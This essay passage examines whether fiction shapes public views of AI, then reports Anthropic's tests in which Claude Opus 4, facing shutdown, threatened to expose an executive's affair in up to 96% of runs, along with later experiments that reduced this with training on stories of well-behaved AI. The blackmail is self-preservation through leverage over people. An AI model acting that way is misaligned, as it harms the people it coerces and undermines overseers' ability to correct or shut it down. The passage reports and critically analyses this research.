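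The magazine says that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI, but most of the surveys did not find an effect that strong. If films have only a small effect on attitudes, hopeful films won't improve them much either. *Robot & Frank* gave students a lasting idea of what a care robot does but had no clear effect on their willingness to use one. New stories may therefore be better at giving people a concrete picture than at making them optimistic.

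Making people optimistic about AI is a different aim from helping them understand it. Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asks why there can't be "science fiction that gives us hope". The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) calls for more varied portrayals to secure public confidence in the technology. But confidence is only desirable if the technology deserves it. A friendly machine can also have an unexplained motive. Suppose a central AI in a story distributes goods fairly for a hundred years, and the audience never learns how its makers got it to care about fairness or what would happen if it stopped. The audience would feel better about this AI than about Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984), but would know just as little about it.

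To improve public understanding, a story would have to show how a machine came by its goal. The short film *Writing Doom* (2024), directed by Suzy Shepherd, is about this difficulty. According to 91.1 Hot FM, it follows television writers struggling to create a realistic superintelligent villain, and explores how such a machine could pursue goals beyond human control without malice. The film answers the complaints about malice and robots, and shows that writers can build a drama around the explanation. Researchers could easily test whether viewers remember the explanation afterwards.

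The 2018 report opposes dictating what writers produce and says that controlling public narratives is neither possible nor desirable. It suggests adding to them instead, for example with stories that compare AI to an ant colony or a business, where no single body does the thinking.

### Stories in a model's training data

Companies now train language models on enormous quantities of text, including stories about AI. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that such text had probably taught one of its models to blackmail people.

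The Indian Express recounts a 2025 test in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of an invented company's email system. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. In up to 96% of runs, the model threatened to expose him. On 8 May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

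A model first learns to predict text (*pre-training*) and is then trained further to shape how it behaves as an assistant (*post-training*). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives two possible explanations for the blackmail: rewards in post-training accidentally encouraged it, or it came from pre-training and post-training failed to remove it. When Anthropic repeated part of its post-training on a smaller model, the bad behaviour fell slightly and then stayed about the same. This suggested that post-training had not caused the blackmail but had not done enough to prevent it.

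In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a longer, technical account of the experiments with stories. They hypothesized that the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, as if its training applied less under another name. They also trained a model on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved less in the tests. Training on a large collection of such stories and of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

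These experiments show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour in tests, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement on a similar set of tests from conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical dilemma, and nobody would conclude that a shortage of such conversations on the internet caused the blackmail. The researchers write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

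The model could also have learned blackmail from stories and news about people. In one test, it had been told to serve American interests, and its stated reason for the blackmail was that it couldn't serve them once it was shut down. This is the subgoal argument again, and not an especially evil motive. To show that fiction caused the behavior, researchers would have to train two models from scratch, one without any stories about hostile AI, and compare them. Anthropic doesn't report having done this.

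Press reports were less careful. The Indian Express wrote that Anthropic had "traced" the problem to its training data, and Thubron (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that the company had revealed the results of its investigation. Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's post, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too." Musk was joking, but "Internet text that portrays AI as evil" could include essays by people who warn about AI as well as science fiction, and Anthropic hasn't separated the two.

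Even if Anthropic is right, its finding concerns language models, not the public. A language model learns by predicting text, and according to Kutasov and colleagues it may continue a prompt as though it were in a story. People leaving a cinema, by contrast, know that the story is over, so the finding can't support the claim that HAL made audiences afraid of computers. It does give people who want better stories about AI a reason to write them apart from their effect on audiences, though Anthropic used a model rather than human writers to produce its own.
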